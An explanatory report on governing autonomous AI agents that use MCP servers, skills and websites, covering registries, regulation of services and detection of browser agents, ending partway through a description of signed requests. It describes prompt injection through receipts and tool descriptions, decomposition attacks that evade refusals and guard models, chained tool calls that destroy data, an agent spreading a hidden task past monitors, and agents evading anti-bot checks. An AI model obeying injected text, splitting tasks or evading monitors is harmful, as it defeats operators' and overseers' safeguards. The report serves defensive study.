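# Governing autonomous AI agents that use public services and third-party tools

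## How does an AI agent use other people's services and tools?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. A person can ask an agent to book a trip, repair a piece of software or file a month's expenses. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it or has it run on their behalf. For most such tasks, the agent has to go beyond the operator's own computer and use services, which are websites and other systems that someone else runs and the agent can reach over the internet. Many services offer an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. For example, an airline's API lets a travel agency's software look up fares without anyone opening the airline's website.

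An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so the agent's developer builds an ordinary program that runs in a loop with it. The program gives the model the task and a list of available actions. The model writes a request for one of them in a fixed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. All the text in the model's input at a given moment, from the operator's instructions to the latest result, is called its context.

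The actions on the list are tools. Some come with the agent. A third-party tool is a component that someone other than the agent's developer or operator wrote to give the agent new abilities. Most third-party tools today are either skills or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. MCP is the common standard that agents use to find out what tools a server offers and to call them. Operators find both skills and servers in public catalogues called registries. Anyone can install a tool from a registry, and almost anyone can add one to an open registry.

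### A small firm's receipts

A firm of ten people might use an agent to handle its expense claims. The agent reads receipts from the firm's email account through the email provider's API. Photographs of crumpled receipts are hard to read, so it installs a receipt-reading skill from an open registry. The firm files its claims on a website that has no API, so the agent opens it in a browser, logs in with the password the firm gave it and fills in the form. It then sends a payment to the employee who made the purchase.

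| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How the model responds to the text in its context |
| Agent developer | The company or open-source project that wrote the program around the model | Which tools the agent can load, and when it stops for approval |
| Operator | The firm | The task, the passwords and the money |
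| Tool author | The stranger who published the receipt-reading skill | The skill's instructions and scripts |
| Registry | The catalogue that lists the skill | What it lists and what checks it runs first |
| Services | The email provider, the expense website and the payment company | The accounts, and what a logged-in user can do with them |

One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, trains the Claude models and also makes Claude Code, an agent that runs on them. The restaurants and taxi companies that issued the receipts are not in the table, but they also influence the process because the model will read what they wrote.

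### One exchange under the Model Context Protocol

Before a common standard existed, a developer had to write a separate connection for each service an agent used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the form of the messages, so a tool's author can write one server and any compatible agent can use it. MCP's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the application that the operator works with. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to four servers runs four clients. A local server is someone else's code running on the operator's machine, for example to give an agent access to files. A remote server runs on its provider's computers and stays under the provider's control.

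A typical exchange then goes as follows.

1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a set of input fields that can carry descriptions of their own.
3. The host combines the lists from all its servers and puts them into the model's context as text. (A host with a great many tools can load them as the need arises.)
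4. The model picks a tool and fills in its input fields, and the client sends the server this call.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result. The host adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next.

The specification's page on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has a harmless example. Stripped of its punctuation, the entry that reaches the model contains little more than this:

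```
name:         get_weather
description:  Get current weather information for a location
input field:  location (text, required) - City name or zip code
```

In the example, if the model calls the tool with "New York" as the location, the tool returns a temperature of 72°F and a partly cloudy sky.

The model has no way of knowing what a tool is for except its description, so it chooses between tools largely by their descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the standard sets no limit on a description's length and no rule about its content. They also read the code of twelve frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, and found that descriptions, the text attached to input fields, and results all pass into the context word for word. A stranger's words can thus reach the model while it plans, while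 it fills in a call, and while it reads the answer.

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may obey text in the material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its operator. Such text is called a prompt injection. For example, a receipt could contain an instruction in small print to forward the whole mailbox to some address. An employee would dismiss or report it, but a model may comply. A malicious tool can also carry such an instruction in its description.

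The Model Context Protocol is designed for the model to control tools, and it recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. How much that person sees depends on the host. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients and report that users typically do not see complete tool descriptions while an agent is working. In two of the clients, the approval box contained every value the model was about to send, but the user had to scroll sideways to read the long ones.

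### How a skill differs

A skill is a folder of instructions and needs no server. According to the documentation of Agent Skills, the open format that most agents use, the only required file is SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and a set of instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads these contents in stages. When it starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its context. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, opening other files or running scripts as they direct. For the firm, the context would contain just one line about reading receipts until the first receipt arrived.

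Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill that includes a script for extracting every field from a form. The agent can run the script without loading either it or the PDF into its context, which leaves more room for other text. But this also means that the model may never have read the code it runs, which is one reason Anthropic advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly first.

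Skills and MCP tools also differ in which program carries out the task. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, nine of which support skills, says roughly that MCP standardises how an agent talks to an outside program, while a skill packages expertise for the agent itself to use. An MCP server acts on the values the model sends it, whereas a skill leaves the agent to act. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that the agent can do so "with the agent's own privileges". The receipt-reading skill, for example, has no password for the expense website and doesn't need one, because the agent following its instructions already has the password.

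Those instructions carry considerable authority. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the text that explains skills to one coding agent's model and directs it to follow a skill's instructions "in place of your default approach". GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, calls skills "executable instructions that shape how AI agents behave". Xiong and Zhang (2026) observe in *After the Party* that identical skill text can carry different powers in different deployments. An instruction such as "upload the file for validation" can do nothing in an agent without network access, but it can do a lot in one that holds a firm's accounts.

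The two kinds of tool are becoming harder to distinguish. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic released a public test version of a feature that lets an MCP server supply skills along with its tools, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」*. The skills change whenever the server's provider updates them, and the user doesn't install them separately. This is convenient, but it removes the installation step, when the user might have read the instructions.

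### Websites that offer no API

The firm's expense website has neither an API nor an MCP server, but the agent can still use it through a browser. In browser use, the agent's program opens a real browser and gives the model a screenshot of the page, a text version, or both. The model responds with an action, such as clicking a button or typing an amount into a field. The program performs the action and returns the new state of the page, and this repeats until the form is complete. Computer use extends the same method to the whole screen, so the agent can also operate desktop programs with no connection to the web.

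The agent thus uses a page built for people as a substitute for an API. It needs many steps where an API would need a single request, and a change of layout can disrupt it. But the method requires no preparation by the service, whose owner need not have agreed to it or even know about it. It also tends to give the agent more power than the task requires, because an ordinary login allows everything the account holder may do, whereas an API provider can often restrict a key to certain operations. Anything the agent reads on the page enters the model's context, just as the result of an MCP call does. The techniques can also be combined. The MCP documentation mentions an open browser session as something a server may keep alive between calls.

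### From plug-ins to registries

Models that call outside software are only a few years old. The online primer *Agent Skills* links today's skills to two papers from 2023: Toolformer, by Schick and colleagues, on teaching language models when and how to use tools, and Gorilla, by Patil and colleagues, which found that models call APIs more reliably when they can look up the documentation. In the same year OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let outside companies offer their services inside ChatGPT, but these belonged to that one product. Anthropic released a first version of computer use in October 2024 and MCP a month later, and other companies' products soon supported the standard. InfoQ's *Introducing the MCP Registry* (2025) reported that the MCP team opened a preview of an official registry in September 2025. Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation on 9 December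 2025. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported 10,000 active MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build with the protocol. Nine days after the handover, Anthropic published skills as an open standard. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw went viral, and its public skill registry, ClawHub, filled up within weeks. By November, ITmedia reports, monthly downloads of the MCP kits had passed 700 million.

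### How many tools there are

The same MCP server often appears in several catalogues. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 155 candidate directories of these servers by early November 2026. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) made the broadest attempt at a total in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They gathered 368,754 usable listings from 17 marketplaces, merged those that pointed to the same code, and extracted the individual tools from the source. About 85% of the tools serve fields other than software development, such as finance, media and healthcare. Afsar (2026) made two complete sweeps of the official registry in the summer for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, and AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* gives a figure for the registry in December.

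| Catalogue | Date | Entries | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 MCP marketplaces, duplicates removed | Published October 2026 | 124,267 servers, 1,328,233 tools | Tang and colleagues |
| Official MCP registry | 14 July 2026 | 16,548 servers | Afsar |
| Official MCP registry | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 servers | Afsar |
| Official MCP registry | 5 December 2026 | 78,140 servers | AgentMarketIndex |
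| ClawHub | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Published November 2026 | 85,130 skills | Yang and colleagues |

The December figure for the official registry needs some caution. At the summer's pace of about 195 new servers a day, the registry would have held only about 45,000 by then, so either publication sped up sharply or AgentMarketIndex uses a broader count than Afsar did. The largest figure cited for skills is four million files, the size of the SkillsMP catalogue's index. Copying probably inflates such totals. Of the 56,245 skills collected for *@skills* (2026), 21% came from two collections that re-host other people's work.

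Many of the listed servers also fail to start. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 responded properly, 150 never started, and most of the rest required credentials. People browsing the registry also can't judge a tool by the definition the model will read, because the registry's format has no place for one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in an August snapshot and found no tool definitions.

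Use is far more concentrated than supply. In the 30 days to 5 December, AgentMarketIndex measured about 99 million installs of listed MCP packages, and ten listings accounted for about 64 million of them. Use is also growing. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート*. Well-known companies supply some of the tools. Amazon's cloud division maintains 138 official skills, Google 92, and the payment company Stripe six.

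For an ordinary job, though, an agent or its operator usually has to choose among tools from developers they don't know. If the firm wanted to notify its employees through Gmail when their money was on its way, it could choose from 18 tools that Tang and colleagues classed as doing the same thing, with names like "send_gmail_message" and "gmail_send". Organisations maintain some of these tools, and individuals maintain the rest. The most popular had 1,015 GitHub stars, which users give to show approval, and the least popular had none. One author had last updated the code 15 days before the count, and another had last done so 480 days before.

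## Why is it hard to govern agents by regulating the services they use?

An agent can do very little without services that other people run, so one way to govern agents would be to regulate those services. The law could require email providers, payment companies and web hosts to turn away agents that do harm, much as banks already have to look out for money laundering. These companies are easy to find, and many already answer to a regulator.

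There are four main objections to governing agents this way. Ordinary services have both good and bad uses. The harm may come from a combination of requests, when each provider sees only one of them. An agent refused by one service can try another. Some agents run on open software with no company behind it to regulate. These objections vary widely in strength, and the one about combinations is the most serious.

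### Ordinary services have good and bad uses

The same email provider may deliver both the firm's restaurant receipts and other people's fake invoices. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) listed 335 things an agent could do in a test environment with real database, file-storage and chat software, such as querying a database or posting a message. None of these actions was harmful in itself, yet the researchers combined them into 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, invoice tampering and the falsification of audit records. Banning any of those functions would also have stopped legitimate office work.

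Often, though, the values in a request show that it is suspect. "Insert a row" is neutral, but "insert a backdated row into the audit log" is not, and the database operator could in principle tell the two apart. Card companies likewise decline a payment above the customer's limit without knowing what the payment is for. So the objection defeats bans on a kind of service or function, but is much weaker against rules about the amount, volume or recipient of a request.

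### Each provider sees one permitted request

Suppose the firm has also told its agent to keep employees' bank details up to date. A fraudster posing as an employee sends an email with a new account number. The agent then makes three requests.

| Request | Company that receives it | What the company can see | Result under a single-call rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | Email provider | An authorised program reading its own customer's mail | Allowed |
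| Change an employee's bank details | Expense website | A logged-in user editing a record that this user may edit | Allowed |
| Pay $180 for a hotel room | Payment company | A small payment, within the limit, to a new account | Allowed |

All three companies have followed their rules, and the fraudster has the money.

A single-call rule checks each request by itself, based on who the user is, what the action is and what values it contains. A sequence rule also takes into account the requests that came before. A suitable sequence rule for the firm would block payment to any account whose number arrived by email until a person has confirmed the change with the employee.

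To apply that rule, the companies would need a common identifier for the agent or the task, so they could tell that the three requests belong to the same task. They would also need to know the order of the requests and trace the account number in the payment back to the email. Finally, someone would have to find out whether the employee really did change banks, which isn't recorded in anyone's logs.

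The payment company could approximate the rule by holding every first payment to a new account. That would catch this fraud, but it would also delay every new employee's first claim and every honest change of bank. To tell the fraud from honest payments, the company would need to see the firm's email and expense records. If providers routinely pooled such records, they would be monitoring all their customers to find a few wrongdoers.

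The agent's own program already has most of the information, because every request and result passes through it. The firm could apply the sequence rule in that program without help from any provider. This would protect an operator who wants protection, but a fraudulent operator could delete the rule. In that case, the only outsider likely to see the whole sequence is the company that runs the model, because the agent's program sends it the context before each step.

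### What happens when an attacker splits up a task

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless on their own. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents on their 253 tasks, which involved 2.61 services on average. Each agent received every task both whole and split into pieces, typically about six. The researchers cleared the conversation between pieces to imitate an attacker who opens a new account for each one.

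Six of the seven agents, including those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the same tasks were divided into pieces, these agents refused at least one piece of only 6–17% of them. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 43–68% of the divided ones. The seventh agent, which ran on a small open model, refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks even when they were whole. Most of the divided attacks that failed did so because the agents made mistakes operating the software, not because they refused.

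These figures measure the agent's willingness to act, and no service provider took part in the test. But in a side check that comes close to a provider's position, Kothamasu and colleagues gave each piece, without the rest of its task, to three guard models, which are trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. On average, the guard models labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. The researchers had designed the pieces to look harmless, as an attacker would.

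A harmful series of steps need not involve several companies. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) describes an agent that compresses an important document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives to save space, which destroys the only remaining copy. A rule that checks each call separately could prevent this by banning file deletion, but it would also block all ordinary tidying. A rule that checks sequences of calls would have to keep track of where the last copy was.

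Li and colleagues generated 483 chains of two to six calls and wrote the early steps into each agent's conversation history. Eight models, all now old, then carried out the harmful last step in 91% of cases on average, within three attempts. In a comparison on 390 cases, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with the prepared history and 73% of the time without it, so much of the weakness did not depend on the sequence. The simulated attacker also knew the tools and the data in advance. In a test of 32 tasks on real MCP servers, where the attacker started with only the tools' definitions, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases. Other benchmarks now cover the same kind of attack, including *AgentLAB* (2026), where it is called tool chaining.

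In one set of tests, monitors caught more misuse when they could see the earlier messages as well as the current one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports tests of monitors, which are separate models that read an agent's conversation and raise an alarm. On divided tasks, a monitor that saw only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that saw everything up to that point caught 96%.

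However, both monitors were allowed to raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is a generous limit. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the better monitor would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors judging the agent's actions raised their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only 33–50% of harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early. They would still have stopped the attack, but often while the agent was only making preparations.

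A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it is told to judge. Pramod and colleagues included attacks that reach the agent through a tool's result, as the fraudster's email does. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the requests in it was about as accurate as chance at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. It was almost perfect when it read the same conversation but was told to judge the agent's current action.

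An AI model wrote the conversations for this benchmark, and the main test had no attacker who adapted to the monitor. Li and colleagues tested an attack that did adapt. When they instructed an agent to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 59% at the first attempt, but returned to 87% by the third. Attackers may also benefit from acting gradually. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program's code. Monitors that were only shown more history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

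All these monitors had access to the conversation in one place and in order, but a payment company or an email provider has no such record.

### Moving to another service

If one web search company refuses the firm's agent, the firm can sign up with another. The registries also offer many substitutes, such as the 18 interchangeable tools for sending a Gmail message. An agent without access to a service's API may still be able to use the service through a browser. Kothamasu and colleagues add that an attacker can split a task across several accounts or models. That would evade a safeguard that tracks each user's recent requests.

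How easily an agent can switch services depends on what the service holds. Search results and storage space are much the same everywhere, but a firm's mailbox, expense claims and bank balance each exist in one place. If the expense website shuts the agent out, someone at the firm will have to file the claims by hand. Similarly, a fraudster who wants that particular firm's money can't get it by switching to another bank.

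A duty on a single search company would mostly lead agents to use a different one, so a rule for interchangeable services would have to cover most of the market, including suppliers in other countries. A duty on a single bank would still protect the accounts at that bank.

### Agents with no company behind them

OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind ClawHub, runs on the user's own computer with whichever language model the user chooses. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) reports that it had two million weekly users early in 2026. Anyone can alter a program like this. A regulator might persuade the project's developers to add a safeguard, but couldn't force it onto copies people already have.

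Most agents have a company behind them, or did until recently. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports on an index of 67 agents compiled by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere. Companies made up 73% of the developers, and 67% of the developers were in the United States. The index lists products without counting how many people run each one, and it predates OpenClaw, so it probably understates the share of agents that nobody supervises. Having a company to regulate also isn't enough, since fewer than 20% of developers in the index had disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported an outside safety evaluation.

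If an agent has no corporate developer, regulators can still turn to its operator, the services where it has accounts and, usually, a model supplier. Whether anyone can find the operator depends on how well services can identify agents, and liability rules determine who pays for any damage the agent causes.

### Kolt's doubts about the usual remedies

An agency problem can arise when one person, the principal, hands work to another who knows more about it and may have different interests. Lawyers and economists recommend incentives, monitoring and enforcement as remedies. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who co-led the work on the index, argues that all three may fail when software does the work.

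Incentives such as bonuses and fines influence people because people want money, which an AI agent by default does not. A developer might build in some form of self-interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. They can motivate a dishonest employee to serve the firm, but an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task.

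Monitoring an agent is hard when it works faster than a person can read, and a firm gains little from using an agent if someone has to check every step. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors, which could keep pace but might fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. Agents can also create other agents to help them, so more things can go wrong. Even when monitoring reveals a problem, someone still has to act on it.

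Rules are harder to enforce against an AI agent than against a human representative, whom a principal can dismiss and a court can fine or imprison. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and the threat of prison or disgrace does not deter the agent. Kolt warns against designing agents to care about such penalties, because an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

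### Desai and Riedl's reply

Desai, a legal scholar, and Riedl, a computer scientist, object that Kolt is asking how to discipline software with methods made for people. They argue that software needs technical limits and that online commerce already has many. For example, a seller's API rejects an agent's purchase request unless it is correctly formatted and includes valid credentials.

In one hypothetical case, a historian asks an agent for a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, roughly the price that automated pricing once set for a book about flies on Amazon. When the agent tries to buy it, the card company declines the charge because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. For smaller mistakes, a customer can set an alert for purchases over, say, $250 and dispute the charge afterwards. If one company's agents cause too many returns, sellers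 can stop dealing with them, so the company has good reason to improve them.

Desai and Riedl extend the argument beyond shopping. To phone in a bomb threat, an agent would need a calling service, and the common ones require an account. Most commercial models would also refuse to plan the threat, because their developers train them to avoid harm.

The reply is convincing about expensive blunders, but much less so about harm by combination. A credit limit and a $250 alert each check a single call, so the $180 payment to the fraudster would pass both. The employee would eventually complain and the firm might recover the money, but only after the payment had gone through. Desai and Riedl also regard a model's training as a strong barrier, which a determined wrongdoer would have to overcome by tricking the model into ignoring it or by finding a model without that training. The experiments with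 divided tasks suggest that splitting up the task is easier, since those agents cooperated without any such trick.

The two sides disagree less about monitoring than they seem to. Kolt also observes that developers can make agents record everything they do, which nobody can ask of a human employee. Desai and Riedl take such records as a sign that monitoring is feasible, while Kolt doubts that anyone can review them fast enough. Monitoring may be feasible for some tasks and not for others. Fines can still deter the company that sells an agent or the person who runs it, even though they have no effect on the program itself.

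### Which chokepoints remain?

A chokepoint is a step that most agents must pass through and an identifiable company controls. Payment is the strongest chokepoint for harm that involves money, because payment companies know their customers, can decline or sometimes reverse a transaction, and have dealt with fraud for decades. But many harms require no payment. Someone who copies a customer database or alters an audit record doesn't need to buy anything. Financial crime accounts for only 22% of the tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues devised, though that share reflects the design of their benchmark rather than the frequency of real crimes.

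Account checks work in more cases. Many providers issue an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer, only after verifying an email address or a payment card. They can then limit how many requests each key makes and cancel it after abuse. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that the people behind social media bots already create fake accounts or hijack real ones, although this takes effort. Account checks don't help when someone tricks an honest operator's agent, because the account is genuine and the agent has permission to use it.

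The company that supplies the model sees the most of what an agent does, and it can also deny an attacker a capable model by cutting off the customer. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave 253 whole tasks to a small model with its refusal training removed. The model refused none of them but also completed none. This suggests that a model's willingness to help is no use to an attacker unless the model is also able to do the task.

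However, that small model dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what today's small models can do. One of the six agents that completed 43–68% of the divided tasks ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. When an operator runs it privately, no supplier can see the context or withdraw access. Model access is therefore a chokepoint only for operators who need or prefer a model that runs on a supplier's computers.

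Regulating hosting companies gives little control over the agent's program, which needs so little computing power that it can run on a home computer while the model runs elsewhere. Hosting matters more for large open-weight models. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters at each step of producing text, which is too much for most home computers, so many people who wanted to run it privately would have to rent hardware. The hosting company can't easily tell what a customer's model is doing, but it knows who pays the bill and can switch the machine off once someone else reports harm.

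## Can a website tell that its visitor is an agent?

A company that offers an API knows that its callers are programs, and it usually knows whose programs they are because each one sends a key. The owner of an ordinary website has much less information, because an agent that works through a browser sends nearly the same requests as a person would. The owner of the expense website may not know that an agent is filling in the form instead of someone at the firm, and until they can tell, they can't apply any rule that treats agents differently from people.

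Sites can easily recognise agents that announce themselves. They could probably also recognise most of today's unannounced browser agents by watching how they type and move the pointer for a minute or so. Neither method works well against an operator who is determined to hide, and sites may turn away agents that announce themselves.

### The signals a site has

Every request to a website carries headers, which are short lines of text about the request and its sender. One header, the user-agent string, names the visiting software, such as ChatGPT-User for the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT. (The term "user agent" is older than AI agents and covers any program that fetches pages for a user, including an ordinary browser.) But the sender writes the user-agent string and can put anything in it.

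A site also sees the network address each request comes from. An address in a data centre suggests a program, while one from a home internet provider suggests a person. However, an agent running on its user's own computer has the user's address.

Many sites publish a robots.txt file, in which the owner lists the pages that crawlers may and may not read. Crawlers are programs that collect pages in bulk, for instance for a search engine. The file doesn't block access, but a request for it suggests that the visitor is a program, since browsers don't request it when a person visits a page.

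Some sites give visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent* that agents can now use their models to solve such puzzles. Sites can also fingerprint visitors by running a script in their browsers. A browser fingerprint combines details such as the screen size, installed fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint records how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

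If the firm's agent runs on a computer in the office, the expense website sees roughly the following.

| Signal | What the expense website sees |
|---|---|
| User-agent string | Ordinary Chrome |
| Network address | The firm's usual internet connection |
| robots.txt | No request for the file |
| CAPTCHA | A correct answer, from the model or from an employee it asked for help |
| Browser fingerprint | The same screen and fonts as when an employee logs in |
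| Behavioural fingerprint | A pointer that jumps straight to each button, and text that appears all at once |

Only the last row gives the agent away.

### What developers disclose

Developers could make their agents easy for websites to recognise by publishing how to identify them, but few do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It succeeds the index of 67 agents that AI Frontiers described, and gives more detail on each agent.

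Only seven of the 30 agents had a published, stable user-agent string and range of network addresses that a site could check. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their visits look like ordinary human traffic. The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets access to websites.

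Staufer and colleagues based these counts on public documents and did not test how the agents behave. Only 23% of the companies responded when asked to correct their entries. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose more than their documentation suggests. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and the platform companies generally leave disclosure to those businesses.

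Some developers choose on principle not to identify their agents to websites. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not follow robots.txt. Comet also did not identify itself as an agent to Amazon, which led to a lawsuit. The developer of another agent, Browser Use, advertises that the agent can get past anti-bot systems.

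### What the fetchers of three companies do

Documentation can be wrong or out of date, so it helps to watch the traffic itself. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) did this at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, from 15 September to 10 November 2026. They studied fetchers, the programs AI services use to retrieve web pages to answer a user's question.

A fetcher may disguise itself, so the researchers needed a way to trace requests without relying on how it identified itself. They set up two websites and created a new page for each test. They added a tag for one AI service to the end of the page's address and gave the tagged address only to that service, as part of a question. Any request for that address had to result from their question, whatever the request's user-agent string or network address. Each page also contained a random code that the question asked for,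 so a correct answer showed that the service had read the page.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the user-agent string | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
| Median page requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Networks the requests came from | One, owned by Microsoft | Two, owned by Google and Amazon | About 1,260 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None observed | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None attributable |

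xAI's fetcher would be very hard to pick out without the tags. It made 8,286 requests from 7,774 different addresses. When the researchers looked up 100 of these requests by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers and only 38 from hosting companies. (Many telecom companies also sell hosting, so some of the 62 may still have come from data centres.) The six requests per question overlapped in time, and xAI sent several even when the page did not exist. A site that counts visitors by address could record six people when one person has asked Grok one question.

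The robots.txt results are harder to interpret because a request for that file can't carry a tag. The fetcher makes the request on its own initiative, so if xAI's fetcher did this while posing as a browser, the researchers could not have attributed the request to xAI. Their robots.txt files also allowed everything, so the study shows which fetchers read the rules but doesn't directly test whether they obey them. Still, a fetcher that never reads the file can follow it only by luck, unless its company learns the rules some other way.

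In line with this, OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request. That position is arguable, since the robots.txt standard was written for crawlers and doesn't mention pages that a user asks for. This gap has prompted proposals for a separate agents.txt. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that its bots respect robots.txt, with no exception for users' requests. Its fetcher keeps each copy of the file for about an hour, so a new rule can take that long to reach it. Chen and colleagues observed the consumer apps of ten AI services. One requested robots.txt before its first page, five did not, two were unclear, and two fetched no page.

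Even a site that recognised every request from an agent would underestimate how much agents use it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and use them to answer other customers' questions. OpenAI's copies lasted about 30 minutes in the tests, and the other two companies' copies could last a day or more. The site has no record of the customers whose answers come from these copies.

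### Recognising agents by how they behave

The fetchers in that study only read pages. The firm's agent logs in, types and clicks, which gives the expense website more to observe.

Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven browser agents use it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained a program to label each visit as human or as a particular agent's. They scored the program by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each kind of visit it finds with the share of its labels that are right.

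The score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, because three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints. It was 0.999 with behaviour alone. None of the agents moved the pointer across the page as a person does. Instead, it appeared where the agent clicked. Three agents pasted text into fields. Manus, an agent from Meta, pressed keys, but on average only 1.4 milliseconds apart.

A second study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), used a wider range of signals and reached a similar result. It compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Some of the test pages were designed to draw out differences. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only two of the agents clicked it. Behaviour alone was enough to identify every agent and every person correctly. Identifying visitors by how they set up their encrypted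 connection, which a site sees before any page loads, was 77% accurate. The connections made by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical.

These scores are too good to expect on a real website, for several reasons.

- **The tasks were familiar.** When Wang and colleagues trained their program on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought it back above 0.93, but each agent used the same few computers or cloud systems throughout, so the program may partly have recognised the machines.
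- **There were few people.** A fifth of the students' visits, about 109, were set aside for testing. A detector that makes no mistakes on 109 visits could still be wrong about nearly 3% of people. On a site with 100,000 human visits a day, that could mean almost 3,000 false alarms.
- **The people were not typical.** Students at one university are a narrow sample. Someone who uses a password manager or a screen reader may also fill in fields without typing, or click without moving a mouse.
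- **The human connections were all alike.** To protect privacy, Kang and colleagues had their participants use a researcher's own laptop. Their program could therefore have learned to recognise that laptop's connection, although this would not explain its success with behaviour.
- **No agent was trying to hide.** Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person at every level would be costly, but they did not test it. Some changes are easy. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type and not paste, Claude for Chrome switched from filling fields directly to pressing keys, though still far faster than any person.

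Behavioural detection also takes time. The program that used both kinds of fingerprint needed about a minute to reach its full accuracy, and Kang and colleagues' combined score was only just over 0.6 after three requests. A minute may be enough for the expense website, which can hold a claim after the agent submits it, but it is too late for a newspaper that wants to stop an agent from reading an article. A fingerprint also identifies the software at best, so Claude for Chrome would look the same whether it was working for the firm or for a thief with the firm's password.

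### How an agent can sign its requests

It would be simpler if agents could prove who they are. The leading proposal for this, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026) set it out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a great many websites, and Major works at Google.

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but can't produce new ones.
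2. The provider publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own web domain.
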